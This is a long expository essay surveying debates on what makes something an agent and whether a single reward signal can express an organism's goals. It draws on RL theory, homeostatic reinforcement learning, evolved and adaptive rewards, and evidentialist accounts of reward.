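Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, go further in the other direction and deny that agency is a property of an individual system. They argue that people attribute agency to one another and to things in social life, and that the attribution varies with the observer and the situation. They propose studying when people begin to treat a chatbot as an agent, and they warn that companies may encourage this to shift blame from themselves to their products. The warning is reasonable whatever agency turns out to be. But people can make such attributions wrongly, as they did when they attributed anger to the sea, so a study of when people attribute agency doesn't show whether they are right to.

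### Systems that mark themselves off

Abel and colleagues partly assume frame-dependence from the start. Their version of the first condition requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings, which they treat as something an observer chooses. Barandiaran and colleagues had set a stricter requirement in 2009, that the system make the division itself, as a cell does by building its membrane. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an artefact's identity comes from the people who recognise it, whereas an organism's identity is its own.

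*A Matter of Time* (2026) takes a similar view, describing agency as an achievement of living organisation over time and rejecting the idea that it is "a metaphor imposed by observers".

This is a good reply to the claim that all boundaries are equally arbitrary, because if you draw a line through the middle of a bacterium, neither half keeps itself going. It is a weaker reply to the claim that an observer must choose a boundary, because the body produces more than one. A person has a skin, an immune system that distinguishes the body from intruders, and trillions of gut bacteria that help with digestion but have membranes of their own. A biologist still has to decide which boundary matters for the question at hand.

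Barandiaran and colleagues warn that if every individual owed its individuality to an observer, each observer would need another observer, without end. This regress shows that not all individuality can come from being observed, but it does not establish that a scientist can measure a system's agency without first choosing variables.

Settling the boundary between agent and environment still leaves open where an action begins. A hand moves because muscles contract, muscles contract because motor neurons fire, and those neurons fire because others did. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) think that this regress is separate from the boundary question and that no single neuron starts the action. They propose two levels with different laws. At the upper level, states such as beliefs and desires change by their own rules, and feedback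 control then adjusts the body to match them.

They also criticise methods that classify a system as an agent whenever that description is useful to an observer. Such methods can predict behaviour without identifying its causes, and the result may change with the kind of agency the observer expects. But their own model also requires somebody to identify the upper-level states, and readers will find it persuasive only if they accept that such states can have laws that the lower level does not determine.

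### The gap between a system and its description

In *Agency at the Interface* (December 2025), Horibe and Suzuki tried to base a criterion on the difference between how a system works and how an observer describes it. They begin with what they call intrinsic dynamics. A bacterium such as *E. coli* condenses much molecular detail into a few signals, including the level of a protein that affects how its flagella rotate, and these signals constrain what the molecules do next. An observer builds an "as-if" model, for example that the bacterium behaves as if it were trying to climb a sugar gradient as efficiently as possible.

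Horibe and Suzuki look for two gaps. The internal gap is the difference between the state expected from the system's own dynamics and the state that results, and the system uses it to correct itself. The external gap is the difference between the system's intrinsic dynamics and the observer's model. An agent must have both the loop between signals and molecules and a gap it generates itself.

| System | Verdict | Main reason |
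|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | Not an agent | It has no large-scale signals that control its parts |
| Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed with spinning weights | Not an agent | Its parts push one another directly, without condensing information |
| Deep learning system | Not an agent | Training fits it to an objective from outside |
| Bacterium | Minimal agent | It reorganises itself to keep its metabolism going |
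| Human being | Agent in the fullest sense | Long-term aims and self-understanding also shape what it does |

One objection is that the external gap shrinks whenever scientists improve their model, and a better model should not make a bacterium less of an agent. Horibe and Suzuki anticipate this. They acknowledge that the model of efficient climbing already matches the chemistry of *E. coli* closely, but say that the gap is a difference in organisation, not an error in prediction. The difference lies in whether the system generates its own constraints, which becomes visible when conditions change and the system reorganises in a way that no fixed model captures.

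Under that answer, the bacterium still counts as an agent, but the gap matters little. If a perfect description would not remove agency, then whether something is an agent depends on where its constraints come from, and the gap is at most a symptom of that origin.

The examples also raise problems. *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because warmth usually means that oxygen will soon run out. When experimenters reversed the link between warmth and oxygen, the bacteria lost this response through evolution, so the change happened in a population over generations and not in one bacterium. Horibe and Suzuki also mention artificial agents that evolved to compete for food and kept their old habits in a test without competitors. Those agents were artificial, but they too departed from the observer's description of the task.

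The measures that Horibe and Suzuki recommend for detecting intrinsic dynamics are statistics that an observer calculates from variables the observer has selected. They concede that these remain external evaluations. Their proposal gives observers better reasons for choosing one frame over another, but observers still have to make that choice.

### Marks left in the environment

A boundary can be perfectly clear and still give a misleading idea of where an agent's abilities lie. Martin and colleagues studied this for memory. A reader who folds down the corner of a page does not need to remember the page number. They call the folded page an artifact, meaning an observation that guarantees that some different observation came earlier:

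P(Oₜ′ = o′ | Oₜ = o) = 1, for some earlier time t′

Here o is the folded page and o′ is the same page unfolded. Anyone who sees the first can be certain that the second once occurred, so a record of the past no longer needs to list it. Martin and colleagues proved that if a history H contains an artifact, there is a sequence H′ with one observation fewer that is just as informative about what comes next:

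I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′)

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

They then tested whether artifacts reduce the capacity a learner needs. Simulated Q-learners searched for a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. Each learner chose its moves based on its current observation. The researchers varied the number of adjustable weights per action and compared an empty grid with one that displayed the shortest path to the goal.

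When the path was visible, learners with 16 weights per action earned more reward than learners with 64 did on the empty grid. None of these simple learners reached the goal with fewer than 256 weights without a path. The reward did not encourage them to follow the path.

However, a shortest path drawn by the experimenters is more like a signpost than a memory, because it contains the solution. The smallest learners also saw only a small patch of the picture, so the comparison varies both what a learner can see and what it can store. Randomly drawn paths and geometric landmarks helped in some cases, which suggests that the learners were not just following a trail to the goal. A misleading path helped some of the simple learners but none of those with neural networks.

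In the most relevant experiment, each learner could leave its own slowly fading trail. Learners with 256 weights and a trail did at least as well as larger learners without one. At 400 weights, the evidence did not pass the researchers' statistical test. Still, the learners had no instruction to leave or use trails. Researchers have argued that slime moulds use their own trails as memory in much the same way.

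The abstract of Martin's talk at UMass Amherst's *First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* called the boundary between agent and environment "more porous than typically assumed", at least where memory is concerned. Philosophers who defend the extended mind would go further and count some marks in the environment as part of the agent's mind. But the experiment by Martin and colleagues relies on a fixed boundary. They count the weights as part of the agent and the trail as part of the environment, and without that division they could not measure how much memory the environment saves the agent.

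Their definition is also very strict, since an artifact must make the past certain. The note to the language model would not qualify if someone could have written it without the mistake having happened. Much of what people use as external memory, including diaries and other people's recollections, doesn't make the past certain either, and Martin and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

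## Can one reward number express what an organism pursues?

A learner receives one number, the reward, at every step, wherever the modeller draws the boundary between the learner and its environment. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis proposes that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of this number. *Reward is enough* (2021) applies a similar idea to animals, arguing that all of a squirrel's abilities serve one end, which might be total satiation over time.

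A reward expresses a goal in the weak sense if it makes the animal's behaviour optimal, and some such reward exists for any fixed behaviour. It expresses the goal in the strong sense if it ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prefer the strong sense because learners in complex environments seldom find the best policy and have to choose among the others.

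### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which goals a reward can express in the strong sense. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories. A history is a sequence of observations and actions, such as what a blackbird senses and does over a morning. They proved that a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action, can represent such preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four come from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

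Completeness requires that, for every pair of prospects, the blackbird either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the bird prefers worms to berries and berries to seeds, it also prefers worms to seeds.

If a bird prefers worms to berries, independence requires it also to prefer a coin toss between worms and seeds to a coin toss between berries and seeds. The chance of seeds is the same in both, so it should make no difference. The same holds for a biased coin.

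Continuity means that an agent will risk any bad outcome for any gain, provided the bad outcome is unlikely enough. Suppose the bird prefers worms to berries, and berries to meeting a cat. Then some gamble between worms and the cat must be as good as berries for certain. If worms are worth 10, berries 8 and the cat −990, the two options are equally good when the chance of meeting the cat is 1 in 500, because 0.998 × 10 − 0.002 × 990 = 8.

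Bowling and colleagues call their own axiom temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same experience in front of two different futures must multiply the difference in worth between them by a factor from 0 to 1, and this factor may depend only on the experience. If the factor for a short flight is 0.9, worms after the flight must be better than berries after the flight by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. When preferences satisfy all five axioms, the worth u of a history splits into its first step and the remainder, h:

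u(first step, then h) = r(first step) + γ(first step) × u(h)

This has the same form as the return in an MDP, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

If preferences satisfy only the first four axioms, we can still assign a value to every complete history. We could then reward each step by the value it adds, but that amount might depend on everything that happened before, so computing the reward would require remembering the entire history.

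A taste for variety breaks the fifth axiom. If a bird usually prefers worms to berries but prefers berries after a meal of worms, eating worms would have to multiply the difference in value between the two foods by a negative number. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, and gave efficient algorithms for checking whether a given task is one of them. One such task is to act differently in two places, no matter which action goes with which place. Both cases are easily fixed by including the last meal or the last action in the state.

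People and animals often choose inconsistently. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it well. That is reasonable for people, who can say what they want. But a researcher has to infer a blackbird's goal from its choices. If the bird chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, its goal might be circular, or it might be pursuing a consistent goal badly.

The theorem also holds if the preferences belong to a designer and the learner only receives the reward. A perfect match between reward and goal is therefore not evidence that the goal is the learner's own.

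### A limit on expected risk

Suppose an animal wants to get as much food as possible while keeping its expected risk of death to at most 0.1. It can forage in a meadow or on a riverbank, or stay at home, where there is no food and no risk.

| Plan | Expected food | Expected risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 4 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Riverbank | 10 | 0.2 | No |
| Coin toss: meadow or home | 2 | 0.05 | Yes |
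| Coin toss: riverbank or home | 5 | 0.1 | Yes |

The animal prefers the meadow to the riverbank because the riverbank breaks the limit. If each plan instead gives an equal chance of going or staying home, both are within the limit, and the animal prefers the riverbank plan, which scores 5 to the meadow plan's 2. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Expected reward can't reproduce it, because if the meadow has a higher expected reward than the riverbank, then a half chance of the meadow and otherwise staying home also has a higher expected reward than the same chance of the riverbank.

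A penalty proportional to risk cannot replace the limit. If the reward is food minus w times risk, the meadow beats the riverbank only when w is above 60. But staying at home beats the meadow when w is above 40, so no value of w gives the right order.

The best policy here is to toss the coin, which yields 5 on average, while the best fixed choice yields 4. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Szepesvári explains that limits on expected sums can make random policies necessary, and that no fixed weighting of the rewards removes the need for them. With a penalty of 50, for instance, the riverbank and home are both worth 0. The coin toss is among the best policies, but so is going to the riverbank every day, which breaks the limit.

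Szepesvári proposes continually adjusting the penalty, raising it when the policy breaks the limit and lowering it when the policy is within the limit, while the policy changes more slowly. The learner has a single reward at any moment, but that reward changes with the penalty. He concludes that the reward hypothesis is too restrictive for problems with such limits, although methods developed for a single reward still help solve them.

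Bowling and colleagues found that goals of this kind can violate Continuity too. Suppose a hedge offers food of 3 at a risk of 0.05. The animal prefers the meadow to the hedge and the hedge to the riverbank. Adding even a tiny chance of the riverbank to the meadow plan pushes it over the limit and makes it worse than the hedge, so no mix of meadow and riverbank is exactly as good as the hedge.

### Putting the past into the state

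A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the state should include the risk the animal has already taken. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) develop a general version of this idea in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. They add to the state a running total of past rewards, which they call the stock.

A bird needs five worms by nightfall and has time for one more search. A near patch always yields one worm. A far patch yields four worms half the time and otherwise nothing. If each worm earns a reward of 1, the far patch is always better, because it yields two worms on average. But a bird that has eaten four worms should choose the near patch, while a bird that has eaten only one should choose the far patch, which is its only chance of reaching five. If the state includes the number of worms eaten so far, a reward of 1 for reaching five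 by nightfall leads to the right choice in both cases.

Ávila Pires and colleagues use the stock for several other goals, including avoiding the worst outcomes, staying close to a target and respecting constraints. They also trained a program to finish the video game Pong with whatever score they asked for, within a range. When the state includes the stock, many, but not all, of these goals reduce to an ordinary reward.

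The method also works for the foraging animal if the limit applies to each life separately. Suppose the animal must never take more than 0.1 of risk in total. The state records the risk taken so far, and any life that exceeds the limit loses 100 in reward. The meadow is then worth 4 and the riverbank −90. If a fair coin toss decides between going to each place and staying at home, the values are 2 for the meadow and −45 for the riverbank. The reversal disappears because half of the lives in the riverbank coin toss now break the limit.

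A limit on the average over possible lives is different. Suppose two animals are setting out for the riverbank for the first time, one because of a fair coin toss and the other because it would have gone in any case. Their past and present risks are the same, but only the first is keeping to the limit, because it would have stayed at home if the coin had landed the other way. Adding the result of the toss to the state doesn't help, since a coin weighted nine to one in favour of the riverbank could have landed the same way. Whether an animal keeps to the limit depends on what would have happened in its other possible lives, and a record of this life doesn't contain that.

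An average over the days of one life doesn't cause this problem, because an animal that keeps count can go to the riverbank every other day.

### Needs as limits

One of Hamidi and Deacon's two objections to the reward hypothesis as an account of living things is that Independence fails. They concede that having many needs is no obstacle, because a formula can combine hunger, thirst and cold into one number. But they see a need as a criterion to satisfy, not a quantity to maximise, because temperature and acidity have lethal limits. They compare a need to the goal of gathering food without exceeding a set amount of risk.

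The comparison is weaker than they suggest. A bird that overheats dies, no matter how cool it would have been on other possible mornings. Most bodily limits apply to each life like this, so a reward can express them if the state includes the right information about the body. The argument against Independence requires a limit on an expected quantity, and the most plausible candidate is the risk of death.

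An animal that avoids a dangerous riverbank might be weighing the risk against the food there instead of keeping its risk below a limit. Ordinary RL already weighs risk this way, because death ends all reward and a dangerous policy therefore gives up some future food. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could offer a lottery between the riverbank and home to an animal that refuses the riverbank outright. An animal that traded risk against food at a fixed rate would still prefer home. The experimenter would also have to rule out that the animal was keeping a tally from day to day.

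Hamidi and Deacon draw on Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who argued in 1956 that organisms "satisfice", meaning that they do well enough but generally don't find the best option. A creature might satisfice because it wants only enough, like the bird that needs five worms, and a reward can express that. Or it might want more but take the first acceptable option because it can't examine them all. Simon had already set out to build the organism's own properties into the definition of rational behaviour in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Limits on what animals can examine are good evidence that they don't maximise anything very exactly, but they don't show that a reward would rank the outcomes wrongly.

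### Incomparable ways of living

Hamidi and Deacon's other objection concerns Completeness. Evolution has produced both grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which lives better. In their view, an organism's ultimate goal is to persist by replicating and finding new niches, and this goal does not give a single ranking of all ways of living. They conclude that no single reward can represent that goal.

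Completeness, however, applies to one set of preferences at a time. A grasshopper never has to choose between its own life and the life of grass, so the missing comparison leaves no gap in its preferences. A preference for survival alone also gives a complete, if crude, ranking. Every history in which the animal survives ranks above every history in which it dies, and histories within each group are tied. The axiom allows ties, and a reward of 1 for survival is enough to represent this ranking.

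The objection would be stronger if the incomparable options arose within one animal. Hamidi and Deacon cite theories in which patterns of brain activity copy themselves with variations and compete during an animal's lifetime. Such a process might produce options with no common scale, but someone would still have to show that the animal cannot compare them.

One possible test of indifference is to improve one option slightly. If a bird is indifferent between a garden and a wood, adding a worm to the garden should make it prefer the garden. If it still has no preference, it was not indifferent before. In practice, it would be hard to rule out that the bird had failed to notice the worm.

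The case is more persuasive for people. Abel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument that things are comparable only in some respect, such as mass or length. They ask what common scale could measure both a walk on the beach and a breakfast. In 1962, the mathematician Robert Aumann had criticised Completeness for demanding too much of the person with the preferences. If somebody has no preference between a just outcome and a merciful one, and a small improvement to either doesn't change this, no reward can represent their values, because unequal rewards would imply a preference and equal rewards would imply that a small improvement creates one.

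### Several rewards instead of one

An obvious alternative is to give the learner several rewards and keep them separate. Skalse and Abate proved that, without changing the states, one reward can replace several only if the goal amounts to a fixed weighted sum of them. This excludes most of the other ways in which an animal might combine its needs:

- It could satisfy the most important need first and use the others only to break ties.
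- It could try to make its least satisfied need as well satisfied as possible.
- It could set a threshold for each need and meet as many thresholds as it can.

An animal that follows the second rule with food and water should look for whichever it has had less of, so its choice depends on what it has already consumed. Adding those amounts to the state solves the problem if the rule concerns the amounts in the animal's own life. If the rule concerns averages over possible lives, the same difficulty arises as with the coin toss.

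Miura proved in 2022 that several Markov rewards together can express goals that no single Markov reward can. Bowling and colleagues add that these goals violate at least one of their axioms. Several rewards also don't determine a choice without a rule for combining them, and that rule specifies much of the goal.

Hamidi and Deacon cite evidence that separate rewards are useful in practice. Simulated agents made up of several competing "selves" did better in complex, changing environments than agents with a single reward. In animals, several independent pathways carry reward signals from the body to the dopamine system. But a system may learn faster from separate signals even if one number could express its overall goal, so these findings are better evidence about how to build a learner than about what a single reward can represent.

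Goals about what an animal could do raise a different difficulty. A bird may want to stay where it could reach cover, whether or not it ever has to. A modeller can penalise the places on one lawn from which cover is out of reach, but those penalties will be wrong for another lawn. Skalse and Abate proved that an ordinary reward can express such a goal in any one environment, but that no single reward expresses it in all of them. Their proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the bird can see how far away cover is, that distance can be part of the state, and one reward will work on many lawns.

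### One life and the average life

Even when a goal satisfies all five axioms, a model can go badly wrong if the modeller rewards the wrong quantity. An expected sum averages over many possible lives, but an animal lives only one. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, study cases where this difference matters. A reward process is ergodic if the average over many individuals at one moment equals the average over time for one individual.

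Their main example is a bet that multiplies an agent's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chance. The same sums apply to an animal's energy. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so expected energy grows by 5% a round. But one good round and one bad round multiply energy by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. An animal that starts with 100 units can expect the following:

| Rounds | Average over all possible lives | A life with equally many good and bad rounds |
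|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 90 |
| 20 | 265 | 35 |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.5 |

A few extraordinarily lucky lives produce the high average. After two rounds, only one life in four is ahead, and in the long run almost none are. If a thousand animals pooled their energy and shared it equally after each round, each would gain close to 5% a round.

The agent can choose what fraction of its wealth to bet, and maximising expected wealth means betting everything. When Baumann and colleagues simulated ten agents that bet everything, all ten ended up with almost nothing. Agents trained with a popular RL algorithm did somewhat better but still lost money.

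Adding the animal's energy to the state makes the reward Markov, but the expected sum still favours betting everything. Maximising the average reward per step doesn't help either, because it is also based on an expected value.

Baumann and colleagues also describe a delivery robot that chooses badly if it considers only one trip at a time. The robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot, so it earns about 89 points per trip on average. A safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80. Over 23 or more trips, however, the safe route has the higher expected total, so an ordinary learner that looks far enough ahead will choose it. With the multiplying bet, looking further ahead only makes betting everything seem better.

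A modeller who knows that energy multiplies can fix this by rewarding the change in the logarithm of energy. A learner that bets everything then gets a reward of ln 1.5, about 0.41, in a good round and ln 0.6, about −0.51, in a bad one. The average is negative, so the learner no longer bets everything. The best bet under this reward is a quarter of its energy, which makes energy grow by about 0.6% a round in a typical life. Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward cannot in general make a learner maximise the logarithm of its total reward. The fix works here because energy is part of the state, so each change in its logarithm depends only on the latest step.

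A learner that doesn't know how its rewards accumulate needs another method. Baumann and colleagues review three:

- One estimates a suitable transformation from data, in place of the logarithm, and rewards changes in the transformed total. It needs a complete record of a run before it can start.
- Another adds an estimate of the growth rate along a single life to the usual expected sum. So far it works only when there is a limited set of separate actions, and someone has to decide how much weight the growth rate gets.
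- The third makes the learner face the same choice many times within one training episode, so that it experiences how gains and losses compound. This is difficult in complex environments, where the learner also has to work out how the states change over time.

All three produced better policies in the betting game, but researchers have tried them only on fairly simple tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft.

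## Where do an organism's goals come from?

If a learner bets away all its energy, the modeller can rewrite its reward, because the modeller knows what the learner is supposed to achieve. Nobody rewrites a blackbird's reward. If the bird learns from reward, something in its body has to produce a reward signal in response to a worm, and a complete theory has to explain why worms trigger that signal but pebbles don't.

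### Reward as the easing of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from homeostasis, the regulation that keeps temperature, water, blood sugar and other bodily quantities within narrow limits. Each quantity has a set point h*, its ideal level. The drive D measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

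D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

H is the present state of the body, hᵢ is the level of one quantity, and the exponents n and m determine how steeply drive rises with distance. A meal or other outcome K moves the body from H to H + K, and its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose energy is the only quantity, with n = 4 and m = 2. Taking the fourth power and then the square root gives the square of the deficit, so the same meal of 2 units has very different rewards:

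| Deficit before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the meal overshoots the set point by 1, which is as bad as being 1 short. The meal has a reward of −4 for an animal already at its set point.

The reward for food also depends on the animal's other needs. If the animal with an energy deficit of 3 also has a water deficit of 6, the reward for the meal drops from 8 to about 1.1, because food does nothing for its most pressing need. Real animals show similar effects, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour. The formula also makes the animal avoid risk. At a deficit of 6, a certain meal of 2 gives a reward of 20, while a coin toss between a meal of 4 and nothing gives 16 on average. But Keramati and Gutkin chose the range of exponents that produces these patterns, so the patterns are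 only weak evidence for the theory.

They also proved that, if an animal discounts the future and ends at its set point, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps discounted drive lowest. Suppose an animal with a deficit of 3 can eat at once, going from 3 to 1 to 0, or starve first, going from 3 to 5 to 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the first route gives a total reward of 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 8.9 and the second gives −16 + 0.9 × 25 = 6.5. Without discounting, both give 9, because a later fall in drive cancels any rise.

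Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount rewards to stay healthy, but this follows only if reward is a change in drive. If the animal instead received a penalty at every step equal to its current drive, the penalties would total 1 on the first route and 25 on the second, even without discounting.

### What the theory explains

A thermostat responds only after the temperature has changed, but animals often act beforehand. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a distinctive cue before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats became warmer than normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal also learned to warm itself at the cue, because doing so kept its temperature closer to the set point over the whole day.

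Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the basic formula. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in another. Only the first group began pecking the yellow key, although the water would have relieved thirst equally well in both. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the reward signal depends on an estimate of the outcome's effect, based on taste and other sensations in the mouth. Water that bypasses the mouth has an estimated effect of zero. The estimate can also be too high, which would explain why animals like saccharin, a sweetener without calories.

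Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) tested the theory on rats' appetite for salt in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. Rats that lack sodium eagerly drink strong salt solutions they would normally avoid. They like lithium chloride just as much, because it tastes like sodium chloride, but show little interest in potassium chloride. Duriez and colleagues adjusted a homeostatic learner until its preference for potassium chloride matched the rats', and then compared its prediction errors with dopamine signals. Both grew when the rats lacked sodium and shrank as the need eased.

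The match in choices is a weak test, because Duriez and colleagues tuned the model to fit the potassium result and gave sodium and lithium the same estimated effect at the start. The dopamine comparison is better evidence because they had not used those signals for tuning, but it still assumes that dopamine encodes prediction errors, which is disputed.

A theory of need also has to explain how animals avoid dangers they have never experienced. An animal can't learn by trial that a body temperature of 45°C is fatal. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, a simulated animal that started 30 units from its set point never went more than 40 units away in a million steps, because each step in the wrong direction brought a small punishment and made the next one less likely. But every action changed the body by only one unit. An animal that walks off a cliff gets no small punishments first, so animals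 probably need some fears before they start learning.

Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover rewards such as company or novelty, which have no known bodily regulator. It also doesn't explain the set points or the exponents, which they attribute to evolution.

### Rewards that evolution could have chosen

If animals inherit different reward functions, natural selection can favour the functions that lead to more offspring. Singh and colleagues developed this idea for RL in 2010. An animal doesn't have to find offspring rewarding for this to happen. Bailey (2025) points out in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* that a reward for each surviving offspring would come so rarely that a learner would struggle to discover the many steps that lead to it.

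Suppose one line of blackbirds finds only worms rewarding, while another also finds it rewarding to turn over leaves. Turning over leaves provides no food itself, but it sometimes uncovers worms, so young birds of the second line learn sooner where food is and leave more chicks. After enough generations, most blackbirds find turning over leaves rewarding in itself.

Programmers have written rewards of this kind for artificial learners. A curious learner may be rewarded for observations it failed to predict, or for improving its predictions. A bird with the first reward could spend all day watching leaves blow about at random, but with the second it would lose interest once its predictions stopped improving. Another such reward, empowerment, measures how much control the learner's actions give it over what it senses next, so it is higher in a room with four open doors than in a locked cupboard.

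Researchers call these rewards intrinsic because they depend on the learner's own knowledge or abilities, not on points from a task. But a programmer still chooses to reward surprise or control. Hamidi and Deacon object that intrinsic rewards only replace one human-designed objective with another. Bailey adds that curiosity can lead a learner to abandon behaviour that keeps it alive for something newer.

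### Rewards that change with experience

Bailey tried to let the rewards adapt. His simulated world contains plants and creatures called Ents, which eat, reproduce and die. Each Ent's reward is a weighted sum of seven components, including food eaten, offspring produced, pain and coins collected. All Ents share one policy, which RL keeps updating from their combined experience.

The weights change through an algorithm that Bailey calls RULE, for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation. An Ent inherits its mother's weights and her expectations of how much reward of each kind an Ent should have collected by a given age. When the Ent becomes a mother, the program compares the reward she has collected with those expectations. If she has collected more reward from coins than expected, her offspring gets a slightly higher weight for coins and a higher expectation. If she has collected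 less, both go down.

The coins were useless, but Bailey gave them an initial weight of 0.3, the same as food. He then raised the supply from 10 coins every ten seconds to more than 100, so that collecting them left too little time for eating and reproducing. He ran each condition 10 to 12 times at each of two rates of increase:

| Condition | Populations that survived, slower increase | Populations that survived, faster increase |
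|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy and fixed rewards | 0% | 0% |
| Learning with fixed rewards | 0% | 0% |
| Learning and genetic evolution with fixed rewards | 0% | 0% |
| Learning with RULE | 80% | 83% |
| Learning with RULE and genetic evolution | 75% | 0% |

Learning alone delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, because the Ents kept getting better at earning rewards that were killing them. With RULE, the weight for coins fell to about 0.03–0.04, and the Ents stopped giving up food for coins.

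In other trials, the coins became "vitamins" that provided energy and made reproduction more likely. Their weight rose to the maximum of 1, and the weight for food fell sharply. When Bailey introduced vitamins to Ents that had never seen coins, the weight for vitamins again rose to 1, from only 0.001. The weight for useless coins stayed near zero under the same conditions. Populations had more trouble with poison. Three quarters survived a weak poison that increased slowly, but none survived a strong one that increased quickly.

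RULE by itself does not favor survival. A mother that collects more coins than expected passes on a higher weight for coins, even if coins are ruining the population. The average weight falls because such mothers tend to have fewer offspring, not because the Ents work out what is good for them. Much of the change therefore comes from selection, which acts on variation in rewards that RULE produces. Inheritance here also differs from ordinary genetics, since offspring receive weights that depend on what their mother experienced.

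As the designer, Bailey still chose the seven components, their initial weights and the rule for changing them, and he kept the weight for pain fixed. An Ent cannot come to care about anything outside those seven components. Bailey suggests that a future algorithm might recognise new things worth rewarding and add them, but he doesn't say how.

Bailey also argues that we could not tell the population's goal from the final weights. Suppose food ends up with a weight of 1 and everything else with almost none. Eating still might not be what matters most, because heavy eating might help the Ents mainly by driving out a rival species that would have taken their space. He concludes that even someone who can see every reward cannot see goals of this kind.

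### Reward as evidence

In the theories so far, the reward signal both changes the learner's values and is what the learner tries to get more of. De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that these two roles are separate in people.

If reward is an innate signal triggered by food, sex or injury, it is simple enough to guide a newborn's learning. But then science and love would matter only as ways to get more of the signal, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces it directly, which is known as wireheading. If reward is instead the satisfaction of acquired goals, such as proving a theorem, we need to explain how people acquire those goals. Learning a new goal seems to require a target that already exists, but the goal itself was supposed to provide that target.

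De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about what he calls basic value. He compares this to vision. Signals from the retina help us judge how far away a tree is, but our judgement is about the tree, not the retina. In the same way, an animal can infer from a pleasant taste that the food is probably good. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less, although the taste hasn't changed. A wireheading button would be like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know how it works.

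In his mathematical version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u of each step, and the learner receives only a signal o. Ordinary temporal-difference learning still finds the right values, under the usual technical assumptions, if the signal is correct on average:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the state before action a, and s′ is the state after it. If a berry has a basic value of 2 and its taste gives signals of 1 and 3 equally often, the errors average out. But if a worthless sweet always gives a signal of 3, more tasting won't correct the mistake. The animal would need other evidence, such as finding that it is still hungry.

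This fits part of the homeostatic theory very well. Taste is evidence about how much a food will reduce a need, and saccharin's taste is misleading evidence. Bodily need would then be a good candidate for basic value, at least for a thirsty rat, but it can't be all of basic value for a person who wants to prove a theorem.

De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He doesn't think anything in the world has to correspond to it. Someone could organise their whole life around holiness, and we could explain their choices even if nothing is holy. This makes the comparison with vision less helpful. We can check a judgement of distance with a tape measure, but it is unclear what would show that a pleasure had misled someone about basic value.

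A commenter on *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, a forum post with a similar thesis, describes a sadist who feels good when hurting people but doesn't want to hurt them and so avoids it. The pleasure may be misleading evidence about what the sadist values, or the sadist may value hurting people but value other things more. Both explanations predict the same restraint. One could try to tell them apart by removing the competing reasons, for example with a convincing simulation in which nobody gets hurt. If the sadist still had no interest, the first explanation would seem more plausible.

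Even if de Font-Reaulx is right, his account describes how people learn about their target but doesn't explain how they came to have one. He holds that the target never changes, so it would have to come from some process outside the individual's learning.

### Borrowed norms

Hamidi and Deacon argue that each of these explanations passes the problem on. A learner whose reward comes from an engineer has borrowed its norms. Homeostatic theories explain reward by set points, and then explain set points by evolution. But natural selection can only begin once there are individuals that survive, keep their internal conditions stable and produce varied copies of themselves. An explanation of goals that ends with evolution therefore presupposes the kind of self-maintaining individual that it was meant to explain. (Hamidi and Deacon end the regress with autogenesis, a proposed chemical process that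 produces the conditions for its own survival.)

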